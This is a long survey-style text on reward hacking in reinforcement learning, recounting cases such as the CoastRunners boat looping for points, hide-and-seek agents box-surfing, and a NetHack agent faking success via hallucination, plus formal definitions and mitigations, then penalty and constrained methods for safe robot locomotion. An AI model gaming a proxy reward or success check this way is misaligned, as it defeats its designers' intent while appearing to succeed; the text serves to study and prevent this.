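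When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper the remaining time as an input and trained it in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This increased the distance it covered within the limit, but it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Without that input, learning often started equally well and then levelled off. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents falling less often as they improved, so that they reached the time limit more often and the learner received more contradictory returns for states that looked alike.

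## Loopholes in reward functions and simulators, 2016 to 2026

The bicycle that circled its starting point could earn more reward than one that rode to the goal, because its designers had programmed only a proxy reward, a stand-in for what they wanted. When an agent scores highly on a proxy in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

Dharna and colleagues sort the known cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the agent follows the rules of its environment, but the reward function rewards the wrong thing and needs to be rewritten. In the second, the reward function describes the goal well enough, but a bug or missing rule in the simulator lets the agent get the reward without doing the task, so the simulator needs to be changed.

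### Rewards that an agent can collect again

The best-known case appears in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect success in the race.

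Like the robot that rolled back and forth beside its dock, the agent found a loop that earned more than finishing. It steered the boat in a large circle in a lagoon and knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored about 20% more on average than human players, without finishing the race.

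OpenAI suggested three remedies: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, and learning from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards. The post reports no tests of these remedies. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. A potential-based reward for position along the course would have removed the gain from circling, as it did for the bicycle.

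Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled under the same reward if there had been no lagoon or the targets had stood elsewhere, so a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together. They report a similar failure in a test based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, but some of the shields grew back. The agents let these shields recover and then shot at them again instead of destroying the units.

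### A measurement that fits the wrong outcome

In 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down and left it on the table.

If both blocks are 4 centimetres high, the bottom face of the red block is 4 centimetres above the table whether the block is stacked correctly or turned upside down on the table. Both outcomes earn the same reward, but flipping the block is much easier than stacking it.

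Krakovna and colleagues describe a fuller specification, in which each condition is obvious once someone has seen the failure it prevents. The red block's top face must be above its bottom face, which rules out flipping the block. Its bottom face must also line up with the top face of the blue block, which rules out resting it on something else of the right height.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally, expecting them to walk. Some instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. When a uniform tower ten metres high topples, its centre of mass moves about five metres sideways without the tower taking a step. Human judgement can also be a faulty measure of success. In one simulation, a gripper looked to the people scoring it as if it were holding an object when it was not.

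### Gaps in the simulated world

These failures can occur even when the reward is accurate. For a 2020 paper, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. They rewarded hiders for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and gave the hiders a head start.

The first versions of the hide-and-seek game had an endless floor. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever, so they always won. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalized agents more the farther they went outside it.

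After that, the agents developed strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged boxes into doorways, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. But later in training, seekers brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

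The penalty for leaving the arena did not stop agents from removing the ramp, because it applied only to the agents themselves. A penalty for losing a ramp would address only that trick. To stop box surfing, the designers would have to change the physics, for example by letting agents push only when standing on the floor. A physical robot could not use either trick, so a policy that relied on them would fail outside the simulator.

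The StarCraft researchers had a similar problem when they trained agents without the reward for damage. Rewards rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the learned policies controlled them, at which point the game's fairly competent built-in computer player took over. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the team had instead added a penalty for triggering the takeover, the same failure would have counted as a flawed reward.

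A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a network on the video game *Doom* and then trained an agent entirely inside its predictions. The agent found ways of moving that sometimes stopped the predicted monsters from shooting any fireballs. A policy that depends on this trick fails in the real game, which doesn't have the same weakness.

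Physical equipment has loopholes too. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that they had used an evolutionary algorithm to connect parts on a real circuit board, aiming for a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. One high-scoring circuit used tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own signal. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so the amplified signal had to look steady only for that long.

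### How researchers collected these cases

Dharna and colleagues asked through their professional networks and social media for stories of AI systems that had surprised their creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. They also contacted researchers who they thought had a suitable story. They selected 26 cases, of which 16 were new and 10 were already public in interviews, papers and posts.

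First-hand accounts preserve details that a published paper may leave out, such as the StarCraft team's belief that training was going well. But the call did not ask for training runs in which nothing unusual happened, so the collection shows that reward hacking occurs with many kinds of algorithm and task without showing how often. The same is true of the list of about 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had compiled by 2020.

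### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the problem mathematically. They compared the proxy with a true reward, a formula that captures exactly what the designer wants. The two are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists among the policies under consideration, the two rewards are unhackable.

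The example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the reward for each room in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Switch that raises the proxy and lowers the true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | From the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | From the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom |

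In the last row, the switch raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5. The only difference from the row above is that the kitchen matters slightly more to the owner.

These robots either clean a room or leave it alone. Many learning algorithms also consider policies that act partly at random, and including these policies makes even the proxy in the top row hackable. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen, every day, and another cleans only the attic, on half the days. The kitchen robot averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while the attic robot averages 0.5 on both. Replacing the kitchen robot with the attic robot raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

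The general reason is that a return is a sum of visit counts multiplied by rewards. In this example, replacing one kitchen visit with half an attic visit raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. Random policies allow exchanges of any size, so a harmful exchange exists whenever the proxy and the true reward differ in how much one visit is worth relative to another.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the agent may use any policy, including stochastic ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable if and only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping is unhackable because such shaping does not change the ranking. A constant reward is also unhackable, but the agent can learn nothing from it.

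Reward hacking remains possible even among policies that already score well on the proxy. Some useful unhackable pairs of true and proxy rewards exist when the policies come from a finite list, but a learner that adjusts the weights of a neural network is not limited to a short list.

The definition is strict because a single harmful switch between policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never make that switch. Suppose the true reward for cleaning each of the three rooms is 1, while the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1.1 for the kitchen and 0.9 for the third room. Switching from cleaning the attic every day to cleaning the kitchen on 95% of days raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.045 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.95. Yet the robot with the highest possible proxy return cleans all three rooms every day, as its owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that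 their definition is conservative and call for work on when a hackable proxy is safe in practice.

### What happens as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and measured the true reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

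| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Cost to health too small | No | No |
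| Epidemic policy | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid*, an Atari game | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces the full cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway traffic did not have to slow down.

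Suppose nine cars are on a road and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second, and each takes 50 seconds to cover one kilometre. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed of the ten rises to 22.5. But if the stopped car waits for ten minutes, the average journey over that kilometre takes at least 96 seconds, even though the proxy, average speed, has improved.

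The change from merging to stopping was abrupt, and a designer extrapolating from tests of the smaller networks would not have expected it. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition and observed one with four of the nine proxies.

Other increases in capability could also lower the true reward. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. With the *Riverraid* proxy that undervalued smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although this proxy had seemed harmless in the main comparison.

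Greater capability sometimes raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. Another *Riverraid* proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The researchers had made all nine proxies wrong on purpose, so the failure of five cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary reward functions fail.

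Whether a more skilled agent stops exploiting a loophole depends partly on whether another policy would earn more proxy reward. The wolf that ran into a rock was stuck on a poor policy until it received more training. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from OpenAI's 2022 work on the video game Minecraft. A glitch could make an item appear in the agent's inventory without the agent crafting it. The agent earned reward for the item but could not use it to make anything else.

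An agent pretrained on a broad collection of human play got stuck on this glitch. Another, pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, made real crafting tables and could go on to earn larger rewards with better tools. The researchers hypothesized that it avoided the glitch because it had a better grasp of the basics. Better steering would not have kept the racing boat out of the lagoon, because staying there earned more reward than finishing the race.

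### Could a careful designer prevent this?

These loopholes are arguably ordinary bugs. The block's reward lacked a condition, the playground lacked a wall, and designers could fix both. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute the fault to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm. Imperfect rewards can still work well in practice. The bicycle robot of 2026 learned to jump onto tables although its reward was not potential-based.

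The evidence supports this objection for loopholes that someone has already noticed, but finding them in advance is harder. After the hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the playground, the agents found ways to surf on boxes and push ramps through the new walls. Krakovna and colleagues argue that many mistaken assumptions are difficult to check because they are details that never occurred to the designer. They also argue that such failures will not disappear outside simulators. In their hypothetical example, a system that manages real traffic might discover a security flaw in the routing software that its designers had assumed was secure.

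A loophole can also go unnoticed until a more capable agent finds it. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The Oracle is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent never left the first level, yet it was scored as successful in 40% of attempts, a higher rate than any earlier method.

The agent was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle. Instead, it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then changed its appearance at random at each step, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. Being next to that monster counted as success, because the success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Earlier algorithms had not found this shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that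 theirs did because its rewards, derived from a language model, led it to explore more widely.

Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced researchers expect reward functions to have loopholes, and they advise distrusting a new one even after extensive testing. The StarCraft case suggests that testing should include checking the agent's recorded behaviour, because the reward curve looked healthy and only the recorded behaviour revealed the problem. Careful designers can miss a loophole, but nobody has measured how many remain in reward functions they have tested in this way.

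### Proxies that work only for ordinary behaviour

If a designer cannot list every loophole, another option is to keep the agent near behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) built a definition of reward hacking around this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They considered the earlier definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive. They also wanted to exclude from reward hacking any case in which the proxy was never a reasonable attempt at the goal, such as training a robot on the exact opposite of the true reward, even though the true return would fall.

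One definition of reward hacking starts with a reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that this policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states it rarely visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

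A simplified version of the boat race shows how this can happen:

| Where the boat is | Share of time under ordinary driving | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open course | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Stuck against the bank | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Lagoon | 1% | 2 | 0 |

Under ordinary driving, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.92, so the proxy looks very good. But a boat that stays in the lagoon gets the highest possible proxy reward, an average of 2 per step, and a true reward of zero. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward is lower than the average of about 0.5 from ordinary driving.

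The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, occupancy-regularized policy optimization or ORPO, subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

J_proxy is now the average proxy reward per step. μ(s, a) is the share of the new policy's discounted visits in which it takes action a in state s, and μ_ref(s, a) is the same share for the reference policy. The multiplier λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A weaker correlation therefore increases the penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the boat example, λ is about 0.2.

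| Policy | Proxy reward | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Always on the open course | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Always in the lagoon | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 0 |

With the penalty, staying in the lagoon drops from the highest-ranked behaviour to the lowest. Ordinary driving spends only 1% of its time in the lagoon, so staying there permanently gives a χ² of 99. If the boat could freely divide its time among these behaviours, the best mixture would still spend about 8% of it in the lagoon, so the penalty limits the exploit but doesn't remove it.

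Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them. This leads to a similar formula:

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The result is a lower limit on the improvement in true return, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. In the boat example, the limit is 0.72 for staying on the open course, where the actual improvement is 1.01. For the lagoon, the limit and the actual change are both −0.99.

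Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than ORPO in all five test environments, which were modelled on real-world problems. Over a wide range of correlations, its returns were also higher on average and varied less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy itself. It includes a proof that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but the resulting policy could still be poor if the reference policy is poor.

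Methods that penalize departures from a reference policy need a usable reference policy and a value for r, even though the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues' guarantee also covers only policies whose states and actions sometimes occur under the reference policy. For example, if ordinary driving never entered the lagoon, data from that driving would set no limit on how bad the lagoon might be.

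The penalty also applies to useful discoveries. A boat that found a legitimate shortcut would receive the same penalty as one that found the lagoon, if ordinary driving visited both equally rarely. If a walking robot's reference policy only shuffled, the penalty would discourage the robot from learning to run.

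## Keeping the penalty apart from the reward, 2016 to 2026

A designer who wants a robot to avoid collisions usually subtracts a penalty from its reward for each collision. The size of the penalty determines how much reward makes up for one collision. Many designers choose that number by trial and error and never work out what trade-off they have set.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point for every kilometre, loses 200 for a collision and earns nothing while parked. Driving then scores better than parking as long as the car averages less than one crash every 200 kilometres, a threshold that is far too lenient.

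In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published reward functions whose papers gave enough detail. None required safer driving than the team's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest, driving would earn more reward than parking at about 2,000 times that crash rate. A car trained on such a reward need not crash that often, since the best policy may avoid most collisions. But if the best driving the learner can find is terrible, it still earns more reward than staying parked.

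In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the chance of ending in an unsafe state, though that chance may still be well above zero.

In a version of their example, a robot stands at a junction and every move gives −1. One action takes it into a pit, which ends the episode. The other takes it into a hallway, and one more move brings it to the goal. If falling into the pit also gives −1, the return is −1 for the pit and −2 for the goal, so the robot gets a higher return by falling into the pit, like the wolf that ran into a rock. For the goal to give the higher return, the penalty for the pit has to be larger than 2.

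Chance complicates this. Suppose that, with probability p, each action at the junction has the other action's effect, and that a robot in the hallway fails to advance with the same probability. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty larger than the following is enough:

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards in the rest of the task. D is the longest average time any policy takes to end the episode, excluding policies that might never end it. C, a measure of control, is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of a safe ending, taken at the state where the switch matters most. A safer policy gives up at most D × (R_max − R_min) in other rewards, and its chance of avoiding the penalty is higher by at least C, so a penalty larger than D × (R_max − R_min) / C always outweighs the loss.

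With p = 0, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives the penalty of 2 found above. With p = 0.25, the robot avoids the pit 75% of the time with one action and 25% with the other, so C is 0.5 and the formula gives 4. The formula gives a large enough penalty but not always the smallest one, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact threshold. In this example, the hallway route takes 1 + 1/0.75 = 2.33 moves on average, and any penalty above 2.33 already makes it the better choice.

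Computing D and C requires a full model of the environment, so the practical version of the method estimates the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest state values estimated so far. The researchers compared this with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with a lava tile, where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. With small penalties, the robot ended up in the lava more often, while large ones slowed its learning. The estimated penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed, and it grew when more of the moves were random.

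The theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode. It also treats all of them as equally bad, so a household robot would avoid breaking a vase as strictly as it would avoid injuring a child.

### Catastrophes that a learner forgets

Even a sufficient penalty deters a learner only while the learner's estimates reflect it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep Q-networks repeatedly forget it. These networks train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. As the policy improves, catastrophes become rare, and newer experience eventually pushes the old ones out of the buffer. Nothing then keeps the network's estimates for catastrophic states low, so the policy can drift back toward them, however large the penalty was.

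A table of Q-values doesn't have this problem, because an entry changes only when the robot revisits that state. In a neural network, every update changes weights that many states share. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since catastrophes become a shrinking share of the training data.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves up or down by 0.01 each turn, with some random error. The reward is the player's current position, but going past 1 means falling off a cliff, which ends the episode. A player can avoid falling simply by climbing when below some height and stepping back when above it. The network soon learned to do this, but with further training it switched to climbing all the time and fell off again. The network also kept dropping the pole in a version of the cart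 and pole task.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state is within a few steps of a catastrophe. It has two stores of its own, one for states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one for all the others, and each training batch takes half its examples from each. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every one. The Q-learning target then becomes

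r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

F is the fear model's prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the fear model predicted five steps ahead. All the learners with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Without a fear model, drawing catastrophes from the ordinary buffer more often did not help.

In the pole task, a five-step warning was sometimes too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended it to 20 steps. The fear model raised the score in all three Atari games tested, but in *Seaquest* the player lost lives about as often as before.

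Lipton and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the fear penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the bound is informative only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in danger states, because the average reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. Some jobs require working close to danger, as in their example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave.

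These results date from the first years of deep reinforcement learning. Most of the walking robots described below learn in thousands of parallel simulations. Many of these simulations still produce falls and collisions late in training, so some examples remain in the data. The problem is more serious for a robot that keeps learning after deployment, because a well-trained robot has few new accidents to learn from.

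### A limit instead of a price

A designer often knows how much of something is acceptable but not what it is worth in reward. A motor's data sheet gives a maximum torque in newton metres, for example, but no exchange rate between torque and walking speed. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the limit directly. Each step produces a reward and, separately, a cost, and the learner solves

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

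J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. The designer may set several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose a robot has three gaits, and the cost counts how often it stumbles per run. The limit is 2.

| Gait | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 65 | 2 |
| Fast | 100 | 6 |

A designer who uses a penalty has to choose a weight w and train the robot to maximize the return minus w times the cost. The moderate gait beats the cautious one only if w is below 3.33, because it earns 5 more return but adds 1.5 stumbles. It beats the fast gait only if w is above 8.75, because it gives up 35 in return to avoid 4 stumbles. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the robot never settles on the moderate gait. It uses the fast gait when w is below 7.27 and the cautious one when w is above that.

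The constrained problem has an even better solution than the moderate gait, which has an average return of 65. If the robot chooses at random before each run, using the fast gait with probability 3/11 and the cautious one otherwise, its average cost is exactly 2 and its average return is about 71.

A common way to solve constrained problems is to let the program adjust the weight, which is then called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

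λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The penalty grows while the robot exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below, and η sets the speed. With η = 1 and a learner that always finds the best gait for the current λ, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Best gait | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Fast | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Cautious | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | Fast | 6 | 10.5 |
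| 5 | 10.5 | Cautious | 0.5 | 9 |

From round 4 on, λ repeats an 11-round cycle in which the robot uses the fast gait in three rounds and the cautious gait in eight. Over the cycle, the average cost is 2 and the average return is about 71, the same as for the random mixture. But no single round produces a policy with a cost of 2. If training stops after round 4, the designer gets a robot that stumbles three times as often as the limit allows. A smaller η reduces the swings in λ, but in this example the robot still alternates between the same two gaits.

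Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that multiplier methods mostly satisfy their constraints by the end of training but are often unstable and sensitive to settings such as the initial multiplier.

### What an average limit permits

The mixture of gaits meets the limit on average, but in 27% of runs the robot stumbles about six times. If the designer wanted the expected number of stumbles to be at most two in every run, the mixture fails and the moderate gait is the best of the three. The usual formula limits only the expected total, so it does not distinguish a limit on the average across runs from a limit on the expected number in each run.

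Kim and colleagues use average constraints, which limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides while it touches the ground, and probabilistic constraints, which limit how often an event occurs. For a probabilistic constraint, they give each step a cost of 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the event's frequency. They note that a limit of zero is hard to satisfy when outcomes involve chance, so they use a small number, often 0.025.

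A limit of 0.025 on contact between the ground and any part of the body except the feet allows 1.5 seconds of such contact per minute. A few light scrapes count the same as one bad fall if the total contact time is the same. To distinguish them, a designer has to add a separate cost for the force of the impact.

### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization, which tries to stay within the limit throughout training instead of correcting the penalty afterwards. At each update, it considers only small changes to the policy and picks the one with the best predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The cost prediction is a straight-line approximation, so the real cost can still exceed the limit. Kim and colleagues found that the method's computing time grows in proportion to the number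 of constraints, which makes it impractical for a robot with many.

Two years later, Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots head for goals among hazards. The program reports rewards and costs separately. In the original version of one task, PointGoal1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and driving through a hazard doesn't end it. The standard limit on the total cost is 25, so an agent could spend 25 steps of every episode inside hazards and still satisfy the constraint.

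Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared constraints with their learned penalty on a harder version of this task, in which touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They tested an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the same learner with a multiplier, constrained policy optimization, and the ordinary learner with the learned penalty. The two constrained methods had a limit of zero but still collided fairly often, because they had learned to head quickly for the goal and take the risk. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered returns.

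So a penalty can work better than a constraint when the designer wants as few accidents as possible and an accident ends the episode. The gaits are different because the designer accepts a certain rate. The researchers had also altered the task to fit their theory. In the original version, where episodes continue after a collision, agents trained with their method still touched hazards less than the others, but they struggled to collect reward.

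### Seven robots and one tuned coefficient

Kim and colleagues applied constraints to walking robots, whose reward functions usually contain long lists of weighted penalties. They kept three reward terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints covered the rest, including joint angles, joint speeds, torques, foot height and the timing of steps.

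To enforce the limits, they used a barrier in place of a multiplier. The learner maximizes

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(d_k − J_k(π))

J_k is the cost for constraint k, d_k is its limit, and t is a fixed number. The logarithmic term falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Its slope has magnitude 1/(t × margin), where the margin is d_k − J_k. With t = 100, the magnitude is 0.01 when the margin is 1, and 1 when the margin is 0.01, so constraints that the robot easily satisfies have almost no effect on training.

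The logarithm is undefined for a policy that has already broken a limit, and an untrained policy breaks most limits. The program therefore loosens each limit to slightly above the current cost. If the limit is 2 and the current cost is 6, it sets a temporary limit of 6.04. The barrier is steep this close to the temporary limit, so it pushes the policy's cost down. As the cost falls, the program lowers the temporary limit until it reaches 2.

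The team trained controllers in simulation for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, six with four legs and the two-legged Atlas. The only reward coefficient they retuned between robots was the one for torque, but even after the program corrected it for the robot's mass, the hand-tuned value varied by a factor of 30, from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah. The engineers also adjusted several limits to each robot's size, and they chose Atlas's hip angles after watching videos of it walking. They argue that such changes are easier to get right because a limit of seven centimetres on foot height has a physical meaning, unlike a coefficient of 0.03.

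In one comparison, researchers tuned a conventional twelve-term reward function for a robot called Raibo and then, adjusting it only for mass, used it on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. The resulting controller followed commands poorly, while the constrained version transferred well under the same conditions.

They also describe an engineer fixing three faults in a simple walking policy. This took three rounds of training with constraints but nine with penalties, partly because a penalty strong enough to stop the feet from slipping also made the robot worse at moving forward. The researchers chose the steps in both scenarios themselves, so the numbers illustrate the argument more than they test it.

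Two of the controllers ran on physical robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. Both walked over stairs, unstable planks and slippery hills using no cameras. Raibo ran at 2 metres per second on grass and climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second, roughly twice the speed in earlier work. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, its sensors recorded these costs:

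| Constraint | Measured cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Joint speed | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Joint torque | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The robot's sensors could measure only these three directly, so it is unknown whether the robot also kept to the other limits outdoors, such as the body contact limit.

The barrier has its own setting, t, which researchers must choose. With t = 10, the robot stayed far inside its limits but followed commands less well. With t = 1,000, its unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. Kim and colleagues used t = 100 for every robot, so they only had to find the value once.

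### Violations that shrink the future

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations (*CaT*). A violation takes away a fraction of all later rewards and the simulation continues, instead of the episode ending and all later rewards being lost.

At each step the program computes a number δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ:

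δ = max pᵢ × min(1, vᵢ/mᵢ)

The maximum runs over all constraints. vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it stays within it. mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violation of that limit, and pᵢ is the largest fraction of future reward that constraint i can remove.

Suppose a joint may apply 3 newton metres of torque and the robot applies 3.6, while its largest recent violations exceeded the limit by about 1.2. With pᵢ = 0.25, δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125. If the rewards from this step onwards are worth 40, the violation reduces that to 35. If the robot breaks the limit in the same way for ten steps, later rewards shrink to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%, of their value.

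The designer no longer has to decide how much reward a given amount of torque is worth, because the penalty is always a share of the robot's expected future reward. This works only if rewards are positive. If the expected total were −40, the same violation would raise it to −35, so the robot would learn to break its limits.

Researchers still have to choose the fractions pᵢ. Chane-Sane and colleagues set them to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for hard footfalls. For all other constraints, they raised the fraction from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the robot free to experiment at first. When any violation removed all future reward, the simulated robot learned nothing. With more than 60 constraint terms, the untrained robot was always breaking some limit, so it never received a reward to learn from.

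In simulation on flat ground, the method averaged a reward of 683, and a joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A penalty-based constrained method averaged 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The team had reproduced this second method themselves, and it converged only after they turned two of its constraints into rewards.

They then tested the controllers on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. One version rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed. Another made this a constraint too. A third applied the rules about posture and style everywhere, when normally they applied only on flat ground.

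| | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint | Style rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Average success | 79.4% | 90.6% | 34.4% |
| Time above the torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

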